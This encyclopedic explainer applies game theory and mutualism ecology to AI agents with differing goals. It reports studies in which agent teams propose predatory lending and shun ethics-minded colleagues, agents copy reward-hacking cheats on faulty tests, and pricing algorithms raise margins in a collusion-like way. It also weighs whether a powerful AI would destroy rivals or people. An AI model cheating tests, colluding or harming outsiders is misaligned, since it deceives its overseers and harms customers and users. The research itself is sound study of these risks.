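# Mutualism and conflict between AI agents with different goals

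## The basic situations between agents with different goals

An AI agent is a program that chooses a series of actions to pursue a goal, often without a person approving each one. Most recent agents are LLM agents, in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses the actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Two agents with different goals may develop mutualism, a relationship that benefits both, or they may come into conflict over something both want. Most of the concepts for predicting which will happen come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on someone else's choices.

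Agents have different goals mostly because they work for different people. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic set up a classified-ads market for 69 of its employees and let copies of its model Claude do all the buying and selling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, with no human intervention once trading began. One agent, looking for a bike for a user with $100 to spend, found another agent offering a ten-year-old folding bike for around $75. The buyer's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and bid $55, and the two agreed on $65. Both agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the conflict between them came from their instructions.

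Encounters like this are still the exception. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for research proposals, most groups of agents today answer to a single owner, and agents of different owners are only beginning to meet on shared digital infrastructure. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many more such meetings, because adoption is spreading, including in finance and military planning, and agents that act on their own have an advantage over systems that wait for a human. Agents can act for states as well as shoppers. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which tests agents in a game of territorial conquest, opens with an imagined G20 summit where AI agents bargain for governments alongside human diplomats.

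### Payoffs, efficiency and equilibrium

A payoff is a number for how well an outcome meets one agent's goals. If the seller in the bike example will accept no less than $45 and the buyer will pay no more than $85, a sale at $65 gives each a payoff of 20. A sale at $80 gives the seller 35 and the buyer 5, and no sale gives both 0.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Chess is the usual example. Haggling over the price of a bike is also zero-sum if the two sides have already promised to trade, since every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. But the sale as a whole is a mixed-motive game, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, because both sides lose if the talks collapse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching page *Mixed Motive Settings* puts virtually all dealings between people in this class. Pure conflict is even rarer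 with a third party, because some pair can usually gain by siding together.

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Every sale between $45 and $85 is efficient, but walking away is not. Efficiency doesn't measure fairness, so a sale at $84 is as efficient as one at $65.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If everyone drives on the left, no single driver does better by moving to the right, so keeping left is an equilibrium. Keeping right is also an equilibrium. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) states the condition formally. In slightly simplified notation, it is uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\*) for every agent i and every alternative strategy sᵢ, where uᵢ is the agent's payoff and s₋ᵢ\* is the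 other agents' strategies. An equilibrium can be inefficient. If the right-hand lanes were better lit, for example, everyone keeping left would still be an equilibrium, even though everyone would do better keeping right.

### The prisoner's dilemma: temptation

Three two-player games come up often in work on cooperation. They can all be written with the same four payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), arranged differently. In each table below, agent A picks the row, agent B picks the column, and A's payoff comes first.

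| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium and the only one of its four outcomes that is Pareto-inefficient. Game theorists label the payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the "sucker's" payoff, 0), and any game with the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. This can happen without any misunderstanding or distrust, because an agent certain that the other will cooperate still gains 2 by defecting.

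*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built on a simple game. In one, a defence minister asks for advice on autonomous strike drones. If both rivals accept verifiable limits, they keep rough parity. If only one does, the other gains regional dominance. If neither does, they end up in a costly and dangerous arms race. Grok 4.1 Fast advised the minister to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 advised limits.

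That split was typical. Across 490 prisoner's dilemmas, with the same model advising both sides, fifteen models reached mutual cooperation 47% of the time on average, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached it 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. When the story was removed and only the payoffs were left, the models chose defection, the equilibrium action, about 91% of the time, so the averages depend heavily on wording. The results also come from models of late 2025 or earlier that were giving advice, and a model may behave differently when it acts for itself.

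### The stag hunt: mistrust

Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can go after hares alone. If one waits for the stag while the other chases hares, the first gets nothing and the second gets all the hares. If both chase hares, they share them.

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt reverses the order of the top two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent does best by hunting stag if its partner does too. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium and the only efficient outcome. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and an agent that doubts its partner has good reason to hunt hare.

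Let p be the probability A assigns to B hunting the stag. Hunting the stag earns A 5p on average and hunting hare earns 3p + (1 − p), so the stag is the better choice when p is above one third. Now suppose that an agent that hunts the stag alone gets −5 instead of 0. The ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but the stag is now the better choice only when p is above three quarters. Two situations with the same ranking can therefore require very different amounts of trust.

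Cobben and colleagues place the adoption of safe practices in this class. Suppose two investment firms use trading agents that can either hold or sell their assets when prices fall suddenly. If both agents hold, the panic passes and both do well. If one sells while the other holds, the seller gets a tolerable price and the holder takes the worst loss. If both sell, they deepen the crash. Each agent may sell because it expects the other to, even though both would do better if both held.

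The fifteen models reached the best joint outcome in 57% of the stag hunts, but results varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 reached it in 59% of prisoner's dilemmas but only 31% of stag hunts, while Gemini 3 Flash reached it in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of stag hunts. A model that resists the temptation to defect can evidently still fail to trust the other player to cooperate, and vice versa.

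Talking should help in a stag hunt. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that announcing "stag" is self-committing, meaning that if the partner believes it, the speaker's best move is to carry it out.

### Chicken: clashing demands

In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes that the other will swerve.

| Chicken | B yields | B insists |
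|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A insists** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken swaps the two lowest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. If one agent insists, the other now does better by yielding than by insisting too and causing a crash. There are two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other yields, and each agent prefers the one where the other yields. Every outcome except the crash is efficient, so efficiency can't determine which agent should yield.

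Two driverless cars from different companies are in this position when they meet where the road narrows to one lane. Dafoe and colleagues mention a real version of this problem, in which self-driving cars coped well with other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, who would inch forward at intersections.

Identical agents have a particular problem with chicken, because nothing determines which of them should yield. In the only equilibrium that treats them the same, each chooses at random. If B yields with probability q, A earns 3q + (1 − q) by yielding and 5q by insisting, and the two are equal at q = 1/3. When each agent yields a third of the time, they crash in four cases out of nine and average about 1.7 each, compared with 3 each if both yielded.

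Reassurance helps players cooperate in a stag hunt, but it can do harm in chicken. In the *GT-HarmBench* chicken scenarios, both sides cooperated 77% of the time, presumably because the crash is so bad. The researchers then gave six models prompts in which the two sides could first exchange non-binding messages, or had a contract. Mutual crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. When told that the other side would swerve, the models often went straight, which is the best reply if the other side does swerve.

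### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by how much the agents' goals overlap and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

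They define conflict as any inefficient outcome of a mixed-motive game. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake, and it would include a town where every AI assistant books a table at every restaurant and later cancels most of them. Conflict in the narrower sense is a fight that leaves every party worse off than some available settlement. Collusion is the opposite failure, in which agents cooperate where others need them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense.

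Mutual defection and the crash in chicken are plainly conflict. The stag hunt is harder to classify. When both hunters settle for hare, the outcome is inefficient and their payoffs are not identical, so it is conflict by definition, but the remedy looks much more like the one for miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by accepting that miscoordination can occur where goals mostly coincide.

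Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They do not expect the same of conflict, where greater ability may even make outcomes worse. Making each agent faithful to its own user does not resolve conflict either, because agents that faithfully serve users with conflicting goals will have conflicting goals too.

### Cooperative AI as a research field

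The field of cooperative AI studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues named the field and set its agenda in 2020. They distinguished the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its own user wants, which belongs to AI alignment, from the "horizontal" problem of getting several parties with their own aims to work together. They also thought that AI research had focused too much on zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-player poker. Around 10 to 15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

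The field now has money and a clearer list of problems. Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA joined the Cooperative AI Foundation in its $10 million funding call. Topics at the foundation's August 2026 summer school included tests for groups of agents, collusion detection, and how agents should choose when a game has several equilibria (Cooperative AI Foundation, *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, 2026).

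*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) examines why agents cooperate, starting from incidents in which OpenAI models helped one another during training, often at some cost to their own chance of success. An agent might do this because it values the group for its own sake, or because the others share its goals and helping them advances those goals. Both kinds of agent behave the same way until their interests diverge from those of the others. Then an agent that values the group should keep cooperating, and one that helped only as a means should stop. Most agents that serve different users start out with diverging interests, so the main question for the rest of the subject is which features of a situation make cooperation last and which make conflict unavoidable.

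## What mutualism and an adversarial stance are

A soybean plant and the bacteria in its roots supply each other with food, a relationship biologists call mutualism. *Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021) defines it as an interaction between two species that benefits both. Nearly every species takes part in at least one, through pollination, seed dispersal, protection or an exchange of resources. For AI agents, we can measure benefit by payoffs instead of growth and offspring. Two agents are in a mutualism if each gets a higher payoff than it would without the other, even if neither cares how the other does.

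In a mutualism, both sides are better off than they would be with no relationship at all. Suppose an agent threatens to leak a company's data unless the company's own agent pays $1,000. Both sides may prefer the payment to the leak, but the company would be better off if it had never met the blackmailer. Only the blackmailer gains, so the relationship is not a mutualism.

| Relation | Agent A | Agent B | Example |
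|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | gains | gains | A sells B's user a bike at a price that suits both users |
| Altruism | loses | gains | A gives B computing time that A's own user needed |
| Parasitism | gains | loses | A copies the output of B's paid service and resells it |
| Avoidance | gives up a little | gives up a little | A and B trade in different markets so as not to clash |
| Indifference | pursues its own goal | may lose nothing or everything | A floods a shared server, and B's requests stop getting through |

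An altruist ends up worse off for helping. According to *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, natural selection preserves such behaviour only among close relatives, who share many of the same genes. This is why *Plant cooperation* finds no counterpart to altruism between species. AI agents don't have this restriction, because their goals come from training and instructions. A developer could train an agent to make sacrifices for strangers.

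Reciprocity is not in the table because it is a way of sustaining a relationship, whatever the relationship's effects. An agent reciprocates when it helps another because the other helped it, or so that the other will help it later.

### What keeps a mutualism going

Some mutualisms persist without anyone working to maintain them. An animal that joins a flock lowers both its own risk of being caught by a predator and its neighbours' risk. *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field's first fifty years, uses the term by-product mutualism for cases like this, in which ordinary selfish behaviour happens to help others. Similarly, an AI agent that reports a fraudulent seller to protect its own user also protects other buyers on the site. It has no reason to stop helping them, because the same report protects its user.

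An agent can also give something up to increase the by-product. Suppose a marketplace gives its sellers a free translation tool. The sellers use it to reach more customers, and the marketplace collects more fees. Biologists call this pseudo-reciprocity. The partner returns the favour by pursuing its own immediate interest. In true reciprocity, the partner has to give something up to return the favour, so the giver must watch for cheating. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* finds that superb starlings help each other in a pattern that fits reciprocity, but notes that pseudo-reciprocity is difficult to rule out, because almost any help might bring the helper some by-product later, such as access to a mate.

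When an agent does gain by cheating, its partners need some protection, such as partner choice, the freedom to leave. The buyer in the bike example would pay as much as $85, but if a second seller offers an equally good bike for $60, the first can no longer get more than $60. Partner choice doesn't protect an agent that has no alternative partner. *Free to choose* contrasts partner choice with partner control, in which an agent tries to change the behaviour of its existing partner.

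A soybean plant is in roughly that position, since it can't easily move its roots to better bacteria. The bacteria, called rhizobia, live in small swellings on the roots called nodules. They fix nitrogen, turning it from a gas in the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Blackman explains in *Rooting out the cheats* that fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, so a strain that stopped doing it should grow faster. The problem is worse when strains share a plant. Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues (2007) point out in *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* that several strains usually infect the same plant, which creates a potential tragedy of the commons because a strain that uses energy to keep the plant healthy also helps feed its rivals.

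*Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, 2003) tested whether plants punish bacteria that stop fixing nitrogen. The researchers forced a normally cooperative strain to cheat by replacing the air with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system and to individual nodules. The bacteria that failed to fix nitrogen had about 50% less reproductive success. Measurements suggested that the plant might be punishing them by cutting their oxygen supply.

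Because the strain was the same throughout, the plants must have been responding to what the bacteria delivered, not to which bacteria they were. The punishment doesn't have to be a sacrifice for the plant. In the model in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, by West, Kiers and colleagues, the individual that imposes sanctions benefits from doing so. Still, less helpful strains persist in nature, so sanctions reduce cheating without ending it. To impose sanctions, the plant must also be able to detect, in some way, what each nodule provides, and it must control something the bacteria need. Many AI agents would fail to meet these two requirements.

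### The adversarial stance

An agent takes an adversarial stance when its policy is to treat another agent as an opponent to be weakened, whatever the true payoffs are. This can be modelled as an agent maximising its lead, meaning its own payoff minus the other's. This policy is right in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, because the move that gives the largest lead also gives the largest payoff.

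In the stag hunt the policy is mistaken. With the same payoffs as before, A's lead in each case is as follows.

| A's lead over B | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 0 | −3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3 | 0 |

Chasing hares gives A the larger lead whatever B does, so an adversarial A never hunts the stag. Two such agents end up with 1 each when they could have had 5 each. In chicken, an adversarial agent always insists, so two of them crash every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, an adversarial stance doesn't change what the agent does, because defecting maximises both its lead and its own payoff.

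So one hostile-looking move reveals little about an agent's stance. An agent that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may have no ill will toward the other, and an agent that chases hares may just doubt that its partner will hunt the stag. A guarantee that B will hunt the stag would distinguish mistrust from an adversarial stance. A merely mistrustful A would switch to the stag, because that raises its own payoff from 3 to 5, but an adversarial A would keep chasing hares, because that leaves it 3 ahead of B instead of level.

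An agent can also make the opposite mistake of treating an opponent as a partner. If it shows its cards to a poker opponent, it will lose its user's money.

### Two meanings of stability

When ecologists call a relationship stable, they usually mean that it returns to balance after a disturbance, while game theorists mean that nobody gains by deviating from it. A relationship can be stable in one sense but not the other.

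The oldest model of mutualism deals with the first kind of stability. Gause and Witt adapted it from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists also use for predators and competitors. As Hale and Valdovinos present it, the first species grows at the rate

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ + a₁₂N₂ − N₁) / K₁,

and the second follows the same equation with the numbers swapped. N₁ and N₂ are the two populations, and r₁ is how fast the first species can grow. K₁ is its carrying capacity, the population that the environment supports when the species lives alone. The coefficient a₁₂ is the benefit: how many more of species 1 the environment can support for each additional member of species 2.

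Suppose both carrying capacities are 100 and both benefits are 0.5. Growth stops when N₁ = 100 + 0.5N₂ and N₂ = 100 + 0.5N₁. Putting the second equation into the first gives N₁ = 150 + 0.25N₁, so N₁ = 200, and by symmetry N₂ = 200. Each species is twice as numerous as it would be alone. If a drought cuts both to 120, the environment can support 100 + 60 = 160 of each, so both recover. If both reach 300, the environment can support only 250 of each, so both shrink.

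This works because the feedback fades. One extra member of species 1 supports half an extra member of species 2, which supports a quarter of an extra member of species 1, and so on. In general, the balance is at

N₁ = (K₁ + a₁₂K₂) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁),

and it exists only if the two benefit coefficients multiply to less than 1. One of them may be large if the other is small enough. With benefits of 0.9 each, the populations settle at 1,000. With benefits of 1.2 each, every round of feedback is bigger than the one before and both populations grow forever.

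No real population does that, so later models let the benefit level off, as it must when a plant already has all the pollinators it can use. Hale and Valdovinos find that these models agree on the main results whatever the biological details. The species coexist stably at high numbers, but if at least one can't survive alone, the partnership collapses when numbers fall below a threshold. In some models a partner that becomes too numerous does more harm than good, and the mutualism turns into parasitism.

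This analysis doesn't cover the second kind of stability, because the model fixes the benefits in advance. Suppose all of species 2 withholds its help, so that a₁₂ drops to 0. Species 1 falls to 100, and species 2 then falls from 200 to 150. The species as a whole does worse by withholding, but a single bacterium that stops fixing nitrogen saves all the energy it would have used and bears only a tiny part of the loss. The equations don't include individuals or the energy they spend on helping, so they can't show this incentive to withhold help.

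The stag hunt shows how the two tests can give different results in the other direction. Suppose hunters in a large group meet in random pairs, and all of them hunt stag. No one gains by switching to hare, because stag is the better choice as long as more than a third of the others hunt it. If a rumour leads a quarter of the hunters to switch to hare, stag is still the better choice and they return to it. If three quarters switch, the remaining quarter have reason to switch too, and the group doesn't recover.

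Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, applies the ecological approach to people and AI systems. The model tracks physical viability, trust, social legitimacy and the development of AI, and all of these move uphill on a single function:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC.

S is safety, U is mutual usefulness, R is reversibility, D is the freedom of AI systems to develop and C is conflict. The Greek letters are weights. Chakraborty proves that the system settles at a single balance point if the weakest combined restraint from self-limitation, governance and the penalty on conflict is stronger than the strongest mutual coupling. In the simplest case, with two variables that each limit themselves with strength 1 and boost each other with strength a, the condition is a < 1, which is the Lotka–Volterra condition for two equal partners.

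The main addition is governance, which enlarges the stable region but can be excessive. In the simulations, an index of coexistence reaches 0.991 in the baseline case, 0.320 without governance and 0.352 with too much of it. Of 1,225 starting points on a grid, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a state in which nobody benefits much. These percentages depend on the grid and on parameters that Chakraborty did not estimate from data, so they are not forecasts.

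The bigger limitation is that everything in the model acts to increase the same function, so no agent ever gains by making another worse off. Chakraborty acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic adaptation, hidden information and deliberate misrepresentation. We can therefore use it to work out whether a partnership would recover from a shock, but not whether a partner would do better by cheating.

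### The argument from nature

The sheer number of peaceful relationships in nature suggests a hopeful argument about powerful AI. As an argument about people and AI, it goes like this:

1. Powerful parties with different goals mostly settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. It is rare for one to destroy or subjugate the other.
2. Nothing in the behaviour of AI systems so far suggests that they will break this pattern.
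3. Greater capability gives no reason to expect a break either. It makes destroying a rival cheaper, but it makes avoiding the rival or trading with it cheaper as well.
4. So a powerful AI whose goals differ from ours will probably cooperate with people, keep out of their way or ignore them.

The first premise has many examples. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young. The wolves leave the young alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys, and the monkeys may get some protection from other predators. Most people have never thought about plankton, and though people could wipe out a great many jellyfish, they find it easier to swim somewhere else. Rival gangs more often divide up a city than fight to the finish, partly because a desperate gang can do a lot of damage.

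Parts of this carry over to two AI agents with different goals. Two LLM agents share a language, which people and ants do not, and this strengthens the case for trade. But two copies of the same model have the same skills, so they have less to offer each other than a bee and a farmer do, although they can still exchange what their users own. Avoidance carries over less well. An animal has good reason to avoid fights because it may die if it loses, but an AI agent that loses may be one of many copies, and its user can start another a minute later. Agents that use the same road or server also can't always keep apart. The second premise is of little use for either case, because we can learn little about systems that people couldn't switch off from a record of systems that they still could.

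The first premise depends heavily on which cases we count. If we count every pair of species, indifference is by far the most common relationship, because there are so many kinds of plankton. If we count only pairs that need the same land or food, destruction will be much more common. Survivorship can also bias the count. Suppose 1,000 pairs of species come into contact, and in 300 of them one species wipes out the other. Someone who later surveys the living pairs will find 700, all of them peaceful, and may conclude that destruction never happens.

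The third premise has a gap. Even if greater capability means that every option takes fewer resources, it may still change which option is best. Suppose avoiding a rival uses 200 units of an agent's resources, while destroying it uses 500 but yields 100. Avoidance is better, with a net loss of 200 rather than 400. Now suppose the agent becomes ten times more efficient at both. Avoidance uses 20 units, while destruction uses 50 and still yields 100, for a net gain of 50, so destruction becomes the better choice. Greater capability might also increase the gains from trade, which could shift the choice away from destruction. If we don't know which effect is larger, we don't know how the odds will change, and we can't conclude that they will stay the same.

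Mutualism protects a partner only while that partner is expensive to replace. People look after bees because pollinating crops by other means would be very expensive. They also looked after working horses until tractors and trucks did the same work for less, after which the number of horses fell steeply. If a service is worth 100 to an agent and a substitute would cost it 5 more than the current partner, the agent will accept at most 5 worth of extra trouble to keep the partner. This is a serious worry for people who hope to remain useful to a much more capable AI. It matters less for two shopping agents, because a seller's agent that loses one customer can usually look for another.

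Indifference is the weakest of the three categories because it describes an attitude rather than an outcome, and it often accompanies destruction. People who clear rainforest for cattle mostly have nothing against the beetles they kill. We can't count an indifferent relationship as peaceful without checking what happened to the weaker side. Indifference between AI agents is safe when their tasks draw on different resources, but it can be ruinous when they draw on the same ones, as with the flooded server.

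The argument does establish the more modest claim that different goals alone don't make two agents enemies. Whether they fight depends on what each would lose by fighting, what each could get from the other, and whether they need the same things. An agent that takes the adversarial stance just because another agent's goals differ from its own hasn't considered these factors.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

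Partners sometimes cooperate because it helps them against a third party. *Parasites may help stabilize cooperative relationships* describes how pairs of species cheat each other less when their selfish interests align against a third, parasitic species. Harm to a parasite is not a concern, but the third party may also be a customer, in which case the cooperation is collusion.

AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Nobody outside the industry knew which stations used it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) identified likely adopters by sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and faster reactions to competitors. They found that adopting the software increased a station's profit margin, but only if it had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if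 every station adopted it.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, give the figures in a summary with the same title. Margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% where all the stations in a small market had adopted, compared with markets where none had. Stations in fully adopted markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This would explain the higher margins, because a price cut wins customers only until a rival matches it, and stations have little reason to cut if that happens immediately.

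The stations have a mutualism that is stable in the game-theoretic sense, at drivers' expense. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any company broke the law, and they can't tell whether the stations used the same software. If the stations did, the coordination might have come from the shared program rather than from separate programs adapting to each other.

LLM agents that work together for one client can harm outsiders too. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams built from the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, on 12 business tasks. Ten of the tasks came from real cases in which American regulators had taken action against companies. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business value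 and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent declined to target the most profitable borrowers, because that would be predatory lending. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them loans that would refinance automatically.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. A manager agent split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections didn't consider the people the plan would affect. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. This is partner choice again, but here it excluded the agents who were looking out for the borrowers.

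The effect depends on the model and the task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and a hospital task. It did not shrink on a news recommendation task, where the teams promoted more misinformation. The OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap. So teamwork doesn't always make agents behave worse, but a team may behave badly even if each agent would behave well alone.

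Bad behaviour can also spread from agent to agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

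The shared cheat works like a by-product benefit. The first cheater loses nothing when others copy it, and the harm falls on whoever wanted working code. The results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board, but notes that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

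Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating by warning others. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated even after a warning. In a Google DeepMind experiment from September 2026, reported by the technology site tbreak, a way to fake mathematical proofs spread through a group of research agents. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned the others or filed complaints, but they couldn't stop the cheating because, unlike the soybean, they had no way to punish it.

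## Measuring how far two agents' interests conflict

Most dealings between agents are mixed-motive games, but some are nearly pure teamwork and others nearly pure contest. There is an exact way to separate the two ingredients. Take any two-player game and, for each outcome, give both players the average of their two payoffs. The result is a game of shared interest, in which whatever is good for one player is good for the other. Then give each player half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. The result is a zero-sum game. Added together, the two games make up the original. If the players' payoffs are a and b, then

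(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

In the bike example, a sale at $80 gives the seller 35 and the buyer 5. These payoffs split into a shared part of 20 each and a zero-sum part of plus 15 for the seller and minus 15 for the buyer. At $65, each gets 20 and the zero-sum part is zero. The shared part is 20 at any price, so haggling affects only the zero-sum part. Every game has exactly one such split because, as *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) explains, shared-interest games and zero-sum games are orthogonal, like the north–south and east–west parts of a journey.

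### Two hot-dog vendors

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses the split to work out what two players should settle for. In its example, two hot-dog vendors in a beach town each choose between the airport, with 80 customers a day, and the beach, with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they divide the customers equally.

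| Vendor 1, vendor 2 | Payoffs | Shared part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and together make $400. They would make $680 together if vendor 1 had the beach to itself, but vendor 2 would get $80 instead of $100.

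Kalai and Kalai solve the two parts separately. The best outcome in the shared part is 340 each. In the zero-sum part, vendor 1 does best at the beach, and vendor 2 limits its loss by going there too, which gives 100 and −100. Adding the two parts gives 440 for vendor 1 and 240 for vendor 2, which is the game's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. To reach it, vendor 2 goes to the airport and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 a day. Each vendor is then $140 better off than when both were at the beach. Other game theorists, including John Nash, had proposed different ways to settle such games, and all the main proposals give the same answer when the players can pay each other.

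### The prisoner's dilemma, taken apart

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the shared part is 3 each if both agents cooperate, 2.5 each if only one does and 1 each if neither does. The zero-sum part is 0 for both agents when they make the same choice. Otherwise it is 2.5 for the defector and −2.5 for the cooperator.

Defecting therefore always gains an agent 2.5 in the zero-sum part. In the shared part, the agent loses 0.5 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1.5 if the other defects. The net gain is 2 or 1, so defecting is better for the agent either way. The coco value is 3 each, because the best shared outcome gives each agent 3 and both get 0 in the zero-sum part when both defect.

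The same sums for the stag hunt and chicken show how the three games differ.

| Uncooperative move | Gain in the zero-sum part | Cost in the shared part if the other cooperates | Cost in the shared part if the other does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting (prisoner's dilemma) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hunting hare (stag hunt) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Insisting (chicken) | 2 | 0 | 3 |

An agent that cares only about its own payoff makes the uncooperative move when the gain is bigger than the cost. The zero-sum part is half an agent's lead over the other, so an agent that takes the adversarial stance considers only the gain, which is positive in all three games.

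The coco value is 3 for each player in both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, though the two games pose different problems, so it doesn't measure conflict. A rough measure is how much the zero-sum and shared parts each vary between outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the zero-sum part ranges over 5 points and the shared part over 2. In chicken the ranges are 4 and 3, and in the stag hunt they are 3 and 4. By this measure the stag hunt has the least conflict, which fits the idea that its main problem is trust.

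A technical objection to any such measure is that it can change when neither agent's incentives do. Suppose a sponsor pays agent A an extra 10 whenever agent B cooperates. A can't affect the bonus by its own choice and B doesn't receive it, so neither has any new reason to act differently. But the zero-sum part now ranges over 10 points instead of 5. For this reason, *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) uses a different split, which sets aside payoffs that don't affect anyone's incentives. That seems right for agents that can't make deals. If they can, the bonus matters, because it gives A a reason to pay B to cooperate.

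### What the coco value takes for granted

The vendors need a way to pay each other and a binding agreement. Without the agreement, vendor 2 could take the $160 and go to the beach anyway. In the prisoner's dilemma no money has to change hands, but each agent would still gain 2 by breaking its promise. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that countries may struggle to find an arbitrator who can monitor a deal and hold them to it. AI agents with different owners may have the same problem.

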